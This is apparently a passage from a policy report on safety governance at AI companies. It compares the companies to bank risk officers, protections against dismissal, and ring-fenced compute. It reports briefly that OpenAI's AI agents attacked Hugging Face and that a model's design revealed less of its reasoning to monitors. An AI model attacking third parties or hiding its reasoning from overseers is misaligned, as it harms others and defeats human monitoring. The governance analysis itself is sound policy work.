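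In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied how the CRO's reporting line related to American banks' share returns and return on equity during 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better, or at least less badly, than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as the independence of the directors, mostly had either no significant relationship with performance or a negative one. The study covers one crisis, and share returns reflect much besides risk management.

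Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They followed roughly 150 large American banks and found that the banks held more of the newer, riskier derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event) after appointing CROs. They offer two explanations. Many CROs saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, and they believed derivatives could help. Business managers may also have become less careful once someone else was responsible for risk.

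The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index depended heavily on the CRO's rank and pay. A bank could appoint a CRO with little influence, reassure its investors and then take more risk. Derivatives can also reduce a bank's exposure to some losses, so a bank that holds more of them does not necessarily have greater tail risk.

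None of the studies shows that CROs caused the results. Banks choose their CROs, and the reasons for the choice may also affect the outcome. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful CRO and avoid dangerous loans, which would make the CRO look more effective than they were. A bank that plans to expand into derivatives may appoint a CRO because it expects more risk, which would make the CRO look harmful. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time. That removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but a new chief executive could still bring both a stronger CRO and a more cautious strategy.

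The same problem affects the FDIC's observation that banks with poor governance and risk management were more likely to fail in 2008 and 2023. Examiners also find it easier to call governance poor once a bank has failed.

An experiment that randomly assigned CROs to banks would settle the question, but regulators are unlikely to run one. If the OCC raised its threshold to $700 billion, researchers could get partial evidence by comparing the banks released from the rule with those still covered. But many of the released banks would still have to keep a CRO under Regulation YY, and the two groups would differ in size and in other ways.

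The research on banks suggests that appointing a head of safety is weak evidence that an AI company will be careful. Outsiders would learn more by asking whether that person is a senior executive, how their pay compares with the chief executive's and whether they report to the directors.

### HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

HBOS, a British bank, grew quickly by lending heavily to property companies and other businesses. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, warned that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore said his replacement was a sales executive who had never managed risk. HBOS denied dismissing him for his warnings, and an investigation it commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG supported the bank. In 2008, Lloyds TSB and the British government rescued HBOS.

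Moore warned mainly about selling practices and did not predict the particular corporate loans that did much of the damage. But *"An accident waiting to happen"*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' 2013 report, found a wider weakness, which was that HBOS's risk directors lacked stature. They lacked experience in risk management, ranked below the heads of the businesses in practice, and knew that their hopes of promotion lay in those businesses. Britain later made named senior managers at banks personally accountable for their areas.

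Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, a firm that invested one wealthy man's fortune, could not pay for its losses on shares. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in the previous year. It had risk staff and a limit that revealed the problem. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) investigated for the bank's board and found that the bank's potential exposure to Archegos had at times been more than ten times the limit.

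Analysts at Credit Suisse noticed the breaches, but managers in the business let them continue while they negotiated with Archegos over how much collateral it should provide. A committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 but not again until March 2021, a few weeks before the collapse. The head of the business's own risk team had earlier managed the bank's relationship with Archegos, the kind of move the Basel Committee warns against. The most senior executives, including the CRO, did not learn how serious the problem was until it was too late. Escalation failed because a large breach did not automatically reach anyone with the authority and the will to end it.

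The chief risk officer of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, gave up her duties in April 2022, and the bank had no permanent successor until around the end of the year. During those months, interest rates rose steeply and the bank's long-term bonds lost value. Depositors withdrew their money in March 2023, and the bank failed within days.

The CRO vacancy was probably not the main cause. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its own supervision found that the bank had repeatedly breached its internal limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, when it still had a CRO. In 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual exposure. A CRO might have challenged the change, but the previous CRO's record gives little reason for confidence. The bank most obviously lacked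 a CRO, but it also lacked a risk limit that managers could not meet by changing the calculation.

Outside supervision did not make up for this. A later independent review found that Federal Reserve examiners had been slow to act. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), Michelle Bowman, who oversees supervision at the Federal Reserve, blamed the growing number of committees for delaying decisions and making it unclear who was accountable. An AI company with several safety councils could have the same problem.

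### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Among AI companies' published safety frameworks, Anthropic's comes closest to creating a chief risk officer. Under the policy in force in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions on the basis of tests and safeguards. The officer could propose changes to the policy, interpreted it in doubtful cases, and checked that major contracts complied with it. The officer also had to ensure that the policy had enough resources, handle staff reports of violations, and promptly tell the board about violations that posed a material risk of catastrophe.

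Anthropic's officer had, in some respects, a stronger position than a bank CRO. A CRO may have to argue against a new product, whereas a model could not proceed without the officer's approval. But the officer also proposed rules, interpreted them and checked compliance with them. An officer who approved a model by interpreting the rules generously would later have to decide whether that interpretation was a violation. A bank avoids part of this conflict if it gives its CRO a veto but no duty to approve.

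The holder's other job also creates a conflict of interest. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan had the rank that HBOS's risk directors lacked, and he understood the models better than almost any outsider could. But a chief science officer has a stake in the success of the research that produces the models he must approve. At a large bank, the Basel Committee's rule against dual hatting would prevent one person from holding both posts.

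Anthropic kept the post when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the chief executive makes the final decision on risk assessments, and the directors usually learn of it afterwards. Under the OCC's standards, the directors of a large bank would also hear of any significant disagreement between the CRO and the chief executive. A duty to report such disagreements to the directors before deployment would be a small change to Anthropic's policy, and it would matter most when customers were waiting for the model.

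The 2025 policy also did not specify who set the officer's pay or who could remove the officer. A co-founder may have enough influence to manage without formal protection, but the next officer might be an employee with few or no shares and no long friendship with the chief executive.

### Limits for a danger without a price

A bank can set many of its risk limits in money because it has records of past losses and knows how much capital it has to absorb future ones. An AI company has no comparable record of biological attacks planned with a model's help. Most of the harm from such an attack would also fall on people outside the company, so its capital is a poor guide to how much risk it should accept.

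The Basel Committee also wants banks to consider risks that are harder to quantify, such as damage to their reputation, and to use judgement alongside their models. The risk staff should tell the directors about the models' assumptions and where they may be wrong. The OCC expects a bank's risk appetite statement to explain in words how the bank will assess and accept hard-to-quantify risks. Neither approach sets a clear point at which a business must stop.

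Stelling and colleagues describe how an AI company can turn a limit on risk into thresholds it can measure. The company first states the most risk it will accept, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which it can measure in place of the risk, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, the safeguards must reach a certain score of their own. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

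For the model that helped a tester plan an attack on industrial control software, the rule's risk indicator could be whether a skilled tester gets a usable plan within 20 hours. Its control indicator could be the share of such attempts that the safeguards stop across several hundred trials. Both numbers are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own by explaining how a successful attempt in the laboratory could lead to damage at a power station or factory.

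The justification for risk thresholds is the weakest part of AI companies' current practice. Even a precise threshold may be set at the wrong level if the company has not stated how much risk it would tolerate. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining this tolerance. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check. Even a company that adopted the best existing provision on every point would have scored only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation.

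Companies can also weaken a threshold by measuring a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Several of the frameworks took this approach, which could allow standards to decline across companies. A bank that judged its lending only against its rivals' in 2006 would have missed the risks they shared.

A safety margin helps with some of the uncertainty. If testers may have missed part of what a model can do, the company should require stronger safeguards before the model's test score reaches the level the company considers dangerous. The company could also borrow the reverse stress test from banking, in which staff start from the bank's failure and work backwards to find what could cause it. An AI company could start from a successful attack and ask which safeguards must have failed, and whether its tests would have revealed the failure. It could also predict its next model's abilities,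 compare the predictions with the results, and widen its margin when the predictions were wrong.

Where no single score is adequate, a company can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. The company might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A safety case can include evidence that a score leaves out. But it is also easier than a score to adjust to the conclusion management wants, so someone who did not write it needs the authority to reject it.

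Silicon Valley Bank's experience suggests that nobody who wants a launch should be able to change the safety test after a bad result. If the test was faulty, the head of safety could propose a correction, but the board's risk committee would have to approve it after seeing both the old and new results.

With such a limit in place, the engineers who think the industrial-control result is a fluke would have to retest to show it, and the launch would wait while they did. The chief executive could still ask the directors for an exception, but he would have to explain why the company should exceed a limit he had helped set months earlier, before he knew which launch it would delay.

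## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

Someone must enforce limits on risk. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety three weeks before a launch, he can replace her with someone who accepts the engineers' view that a bad test result was a fluke. Removal protection limits who may dismiss an office-holder, on what grounds and by what procedure. Lawmakers and regulators have used five devices to provide it, and many rules combine several.

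| Device | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | Management quietly declining to renew an appointment soon after an unwelcome judgement | Dismissal during the term, unless another rule forbids it |
| Dismissal only for stated causes | Dismissal for the judgement itself | Dismissal for a cause that management has invented or exaggerated |
| Board consent | Dismissal by the chief executive alone | Dismissal by directors who rely on the chief executive's account |
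| Notice to an outside authority | A dismissal that nobody outside hears about | Dismissal anyway, if the authority does nothing |
| Public reasons | Silence, or different explanations to different people | A vague or misleading explanation |

A fixed term gives little protection on its own. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump was able to dismiss James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term, because no law limited the grounds for dismissal.

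### Banks, derivatives firms and data protection officers

The Basel Committee's guidance for banks recommends three of the devices. The board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO) and any "other changes to the CRO position". A bank that removes its CRO should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Because the bank need not publish those reasons, it can be frank with the supervisor about matters it could not safely make public. AI companies have no supervisor with that role.

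American rules for derivatives firms protect compliance officers to different degrees. At dealers in security-based swaps, which are derivatives tied to particular shares or loans, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires a majority of the board to approve the chief compliance officer's removal and pay. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most other swaps, lets either the board or the senior officer appoint a swap dealer's compliance officer and approve that person's pay, so a chief executive can control both. The same regulator requires clearing houses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, to report a chief compliance officer's departure within two business days. Because the notice follows the departure, it can prompt questions about a dismissal but cannot prevent one.

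European law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on personal data and monitors whether they handle it lawfully. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do this work, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks". According to European data protection authorities, penalising an officer can include delaying a promotion, withholding a benefit or merely threatening to do either.

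Article 38(3) forbids only one motive for dismissal, so an employer can still cite another, such as a reorganisation. Germany closes this gap by requiring just cause to dismiss any data protection officer whom the company must appoint by law. In *Leistritz* (2022), a company had dismissed its officer within six months of appointing her, saying it was outsourcing her work. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany could keep its stricter rule as long as companies could still dismiss an officer who lacked the necessary professional qualities or did the job badly.

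The officer in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees. The court again accepted the German rule. It added that officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court later upheld the company's decision to remove him as data protection officer. The Basel Committee opposes similar dual hatting at banks.

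The EU's own institutions give their data protection officers the strongest protection. Officers are appointed for renewable terms of three to five years. An institution can dismiss an officer only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, consents.

### The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and misconduct inside US federal agencies. The president may remove them, but under a 2022 amendment he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons". The amendment also restricts his power to put an inspector general on leave during the notice period, which he could otherwise easily use to avoid the notice requirement.

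On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. Eight of them sued, and Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025) reports that they had received no warning or explanation. The government argued that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress. America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, filed a brief supporting a former inspector general who sided with the president. It argued that the Constitution allows the president to remove such officials at will.

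In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had obviously broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. According to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), they had to show irreparable harm to get their jobs back, and she reasoned that being unable to work for 30 days did not qualify. The president could have given notice and lawfully dismissed them a month later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026, more than 18 months after the dismissals.

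Requiring a board's consent has held up better in court. Under a reform passed after an earlier round of dismissals, the director of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, can be removed only with an advisory board's approval. Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members in January 2025 and did not replace them. That summer, officials tried to reassign the director, Michael Abramowitz, to a management job in North Carolina. When he declined, they told him he was being dismissed. In November 2026, an appeals court upheld an order that forbids his removal without the board's approval, as RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) describes.

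The difference probably lies in how easily the government could comply with each rule. It could satisfy the notice rule within a month, so the court saw little harm in the breach. To satisfy the consent rule, it would have had to fill the board's seats, with the Senate's agreement, and then persuade the new members. This suggests that an AI company's head of safety is better protected if someone must agree to her dismissal than if someone must only be notified of it.

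Part of this law depends on the US Constitution and does not apply to companies. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss members of several independent agencies only for causes such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two of these members without citing a permitted cause, and an appeals court upheld the dismissals in December 2025 (Michigan Public, *Appeals court hands Trump a victory*, 2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of such agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

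A chief executive has no such constitutional authority, and the board can bind him with a resolution. But the board can repeal that resolution whenever it wants to dismiss the head of safety. The company could instead put the rule in its certificate of incorporation, which generally takes a shareholder vote to amend, or in her employment contract, which it can't change without her agreement. If the company broke the contract, though, a court would usually award her damages rather than reinstate her.

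### Whether protection makes people candid

Protection from dismissal is supposed to make a head of safety more candid. In 2025, lawyers for Hampton Dellinger, whose federal office protects whistleblowers, argued that letting the president dismiss him without cause would have a chilling effect on that work. WBHM's *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules* reports that a judge reinstated him, but an appeals court then let the dismissal go ahead. There seems to be no direct test of whether such protection makes safety staff more candid, so the argument depends on a series of premises.

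The case for fixed terms and protection from dismissal assumes, plausibly, that honest safety advice is sometimes unwelcome. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (letter described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

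For protection from dismissal to improve her advice, the head of safety must also be softening it out of fear for her job. The best evidence that this happens is the experiment by Norman and colleagues, in which auditors who felt personally threatened gave lower risk ratings. Their jobs were not at stake, so the effect on a real head of safety could be larger, though it could be smaller if people who take such jobs are unusually stubborn.

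The argument is weakest at its next step, that protection reduces her fear. She has to believe the company will follow its own rule under pressure. The inspectors general had the backing of an act of Congress. The rule must also cover her other fears, such as a poor bonus, a smaller team or a reputation that makes her hard to employ.

Even if a safety officer speaks freely, the directors benefit only if she is competent and they are willing to listen. But doubts about her competence don't justify making her easy to dismiss, because she might then withhold advice for fear of losing her job, and the directors can correct her honest mistakes only in advice she gives them.

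### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined it. Wang helped lead the programme that wrote OpenAI's safety cases.

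All three had also argued for keeping models' written reasoning visible to the people who monitor them. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began searching for the source. According to the fullest account, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

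| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, failed to remove it when she asked, and heard from her within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

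The dismissed researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI disputes this, saying that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the employees had described, but they did not specify it. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason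 for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem.

The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals were pretexts. Companies may dismiss people who reveal trade secrets, and the missing messages made it harder for OpenAI to check what the researchers had sent and for the researchers to clear themselves. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. But one inquiry can uncover different offences by different people. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation.

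A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. They also wrote that they had heard of an allegation about a board-level memo but had no chance to answer it, because nobody at OpenAI had put the allegation to them.

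The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The three former employees consider the terms much narrower than the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The House Democrats had asked for answers about the dismissals by 13 November. No public reply or independent finding on the dismissals appears to have come out by late November.

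### Protection below the head

None of the three headed OpenAI's safety function, so a rule that protected only the head would not have covered them. In Korbak's account, the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him.

It might still have helped indirectly, because a head of safety with a secure job can defend her staff more freely. But she may agree with management about a particular dismissal, or be the manager whom an employee has criticised. Directors who want to know what the safety staff think therefore can't rely entirely on her, even if her job is protected.

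Limiting dismissal to a list of stated causes would not have helped much either, because any sensible list would include mishandling confidential information. Safety staff are unusually exposed to this charge because their work involves telling outsiders about models, and the line between a useful technical detail and a trade secret is often unclear. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks in April 2024. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

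Fair procedure would do more for ordinary staff than a guarantee of employment. In July 2026, an appeals court held that the directors of US intelligence agencies had to follow their agencies' own rules when dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programmes, even though the directors had broad discretion to dismiss them. Those rules gave the officers a right to seek reassignment and to appeal (Law & Crime, *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). Private employers have more freedom than government agencies, but an AI company could adopt similar rules voluntarily. Before dismissing a member of the safety staff, it could give that person the accusation in writing and time to reply. An independent director could then read the accusation and the reply, including any confidential evidence.

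California already gives these employees some protection. Its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who assess the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it may give little help to an employee punished for how they spoke to one.

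### A four-year term and a new model every few months

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give an AI company's head of safety a fixed term or protection from dismissal. Korbak and colleagues asked for neither in their letter. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The closest published proposals, by Schuett and by Gomez and colleagues, are for internal auditors who report to the board.

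Suppose a company appoints its head of safety for four years and releases a major model every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues reported. She would advise on about 13 models during her term. With a one-year contract, she would advise on three before it came up for renewal, and a chief executive who resented her objection to any of them could let it lapse. With the four-year term, if she objected to the first model, the chief executive would still have to work with her on about 12 more.

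Her last three models would still fall in the final year, when she might soften her advice hoping for a second term. The board could decide on her renewal a year early, or limit her to a single term. A single term removes the pressure to please this chief executive but may encourage her to please her next employer.

A notice period also matters when releases come this quickly. In the launch case, the chief executive has three weeks. If he must give 30 days' notice to dismiss the head of safety, she will still be in office nine days after the planned launch, so he can't install a more agreeable successor in time to approve it. As with the inspectors general, the rule would have to stop him from putting her on leave during those 30 days.

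Her expertise could also become obsolete within a four-year term. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Researchers soon relied on that written reasoning to monitor models, but by the summer of 2026 they worried that new designs would hide it. An expert in this method could have seen it become important and start to fail within about half a term.

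One way to deal with this, based on the *Leistritz* ruling, is to permit dismissal for lack of competence. However, the chief executive could then use alleged incompetence as a pretext for dismissing a safety officer who opposed a launch. To reduce that risk, the board could instead have outside specialists review her work on a fixed date, perhaps after two years, against criteria it agreed with her when she started.

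Critics may also object that a protected head of safety could block launches for years out of excessive caution. This is a serious problem if she has a veto, but if she only advises, the directors can overrule her without dismissing her. A head of safety who is too compliant may be harder for them to deal with, because the same protection would keep a friend of the chief executive who approves everything in the post. The directors therefore need as much control over the appointment as over the dismissal.

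### Sidelining, unvested shares and resignation

A company can make a head of safety powerless without dismissing her. In March 2025, the Trump administration put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, so the order protecting its director left him with a post at a broadcaster that was barely operating. An AI company could similarly move the safety researchers to product teams or give the important decisions to a new council. A rule that used the Basel Committee's phrase "other changes to the CRO position" would help, because the board would have to approve changes to the head of safety's duties, staff or reporting line, as well as her dismissal.

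Unvested shares put pressure on her even if the company never threatens her. Technology companies often pay senior staff partly in shares that become theirs in stages over several years. Suppose she receives $8 million in shares, a quarter of which vest each year. If the company dismisses her after the first year, she loses $6 million. If she thinks writing a frank memo carries a 20% chance of dismissal at that point, the expected cost to her is $1.2 million. Protection that reduces the chance to 5% still leaves an expected cost of $300,000.

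The company could agree that all her shares will vest if it dismisses her without cause. She would then have less to fear from dismissal, but her shares might still lose value if she delayed an important launch. Paying her mostly in cash would avoid this, although it might make her harder to recruit. Some people give up their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had done so to be able to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

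Rules on dismissal also don't apply to a head of safety who resigns. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had been struggling for computing capacity and he had reached a breaking point after long disagreements with the company's leaders about its priorities. OpenAI closed the team the same week. A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of safety has a reason to make her job unpleasant enough that she leaves.

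British company law has a partial remedy for the outside auditors of listed and certain other companies. An auditor who leaves for any reason must give the company a written statement of the reasons, and the company must send it to shareholders unless a court excuses it from doing so. An AI company could require a departing head of safety to give a similar statement directly to the independent directors. It would also have to promise that her shares and severance pay did not depend on what she wrote.

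## Protected budgets and compute

Jan Leike said his team at OpenAI was short of computing capacity, a problem that protection from dismissal would not have solved. The usual remedy is a ring-fenced budget, which is money or computing capacity that a company reserves for one purpose and that management cannot divert on its own.

AI companies call computing capacity "compute", and safety staff need it as much as they need salaries, because most of their experiments involve running or training models. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced Leike's Superalignment team, which planned to use AI systems to help judge the output of other AI systems and to search automatically for bad behaviour. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to check that its methods would detect them. All of this runs on the same specialised chips that other researchers use to build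 the next product.

Testing before a release needs chips too. Suppose the head of safety in the launch case wants an AI agent to attempt the attack on industrial control software 400 times, for 20 hours each time, or 8,000 hours in total. If her team can run 50 attempts at once, the test takes about a week. If it can run only ten at once, the test takes 33 days, but the launch is in 21 days. These numbers are invented, but a company could keep a test from finishing before launch by giving the safety team too few chips, without ever refusing the test.

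### How a team runs short without a cut

Companies usually share chips between teams through a queue. A safety team may have a generous allocation and still wait for days if the product group's jobs go first. A company-wide hiring freeze applies to every team but does the most harm to those that are new or have just lost people. Late access to a model also limits a safety team's work, because testers who receive the final version five days before launch can't use a month's worth of compute.

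A manager who turns down the safety team's requests for compute need not be hostile to safety, and will often have a good reason each time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Under those conditions, a chip that runs a safety experiment is one that a paying customer or another researcher also wanted.

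### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the work with Leike.

Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that amount. The team's compute came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team still published research, though one source said the shortage had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

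Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. He had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

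In a *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the 20% promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company rather than a single team. Altman repeated this in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, writing "at least 20% of the computing resources" without the words "secured to date".

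OpenAI's defence has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment. But OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models, including misuse and bias, as additional to that. If this additional work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its pledge with work it was already doing. On the most lenient reading, it also still has time, because the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it has kept the pledge.

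### What a commitment has to specify

The dispute lasted because the pledge was vague on nearly every point that mattered. A usable commitment of compute needs five terms.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what | compute "secured to date" | whether to count chips, hours of use or spending |
| Measured when | over four years | how much to deliver in each year |
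| Controlled by whom | not stated | whether executives could refuse the team's requests |
| For which work | superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | whether ordinary product safety counted |
| Verified by whom | not stated | how anyone outside could check |

The first two terms greatly affected the size of the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total tripled every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. The table shows the pledged compute as a share of OpenAI's total at each point.

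| How OpenAI might deliver the pledge | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units in every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit in each of three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Over all four years, the most generous reading gives 2% of OpenAI's compute and the other two give 0.5%. If the *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% is a share of the company's total compute in early 2024, it is far below the first row but not far from the second.

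Growth may have been faster than the assumed tripling. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion in mid-2025 to $5.56 billion a year later. Spending isn't the same as physical capacity, but if capacity quadrupled each year, the 20% would fall to 5% after one year and 0.3% after three. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply, which can't continue indefinitely.

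Reserving a share of current compute avoids this shrinkage, because the amount grows with the company. The drawback for management is that nobody knows the cost in advance.

### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

The best-known attempt to separate safety funding from the people under pressure to launch came after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the possible damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

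The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. The shuttle programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and they could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore influence their judgement without anyone intending it. NASA had set up a headquarters safety office after the Challenger disaster in 1986, but it controlled neither the safety staff nor their funding at the centres where the engineering took place.

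The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The investigators also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

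Separate funding and freedom from schedule duties solve different problems. If a programme pays its own safety engineer, it can cut her post in the next budget round. Paying her from headquarters removes that risk, but she still has a reason to waive a safety requirement if she must also deliver a launch on time.

NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his power to senior engineers known as warrant holders, each responsible for a system or discipline. Within about two years of the shuttle's return to flight in July 2005, NASA had replaced the warrants, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, with a system that ran through its field centres. Authority now passed from the administrator to the chief engineer and the centre directors, and from them to engineers who worked alongside each project. Safety and crew health had similar chains of authority.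 NASA still paid the people who held this authority with money from outside the projects they checked, and they could take a disagreement up to the administrator.

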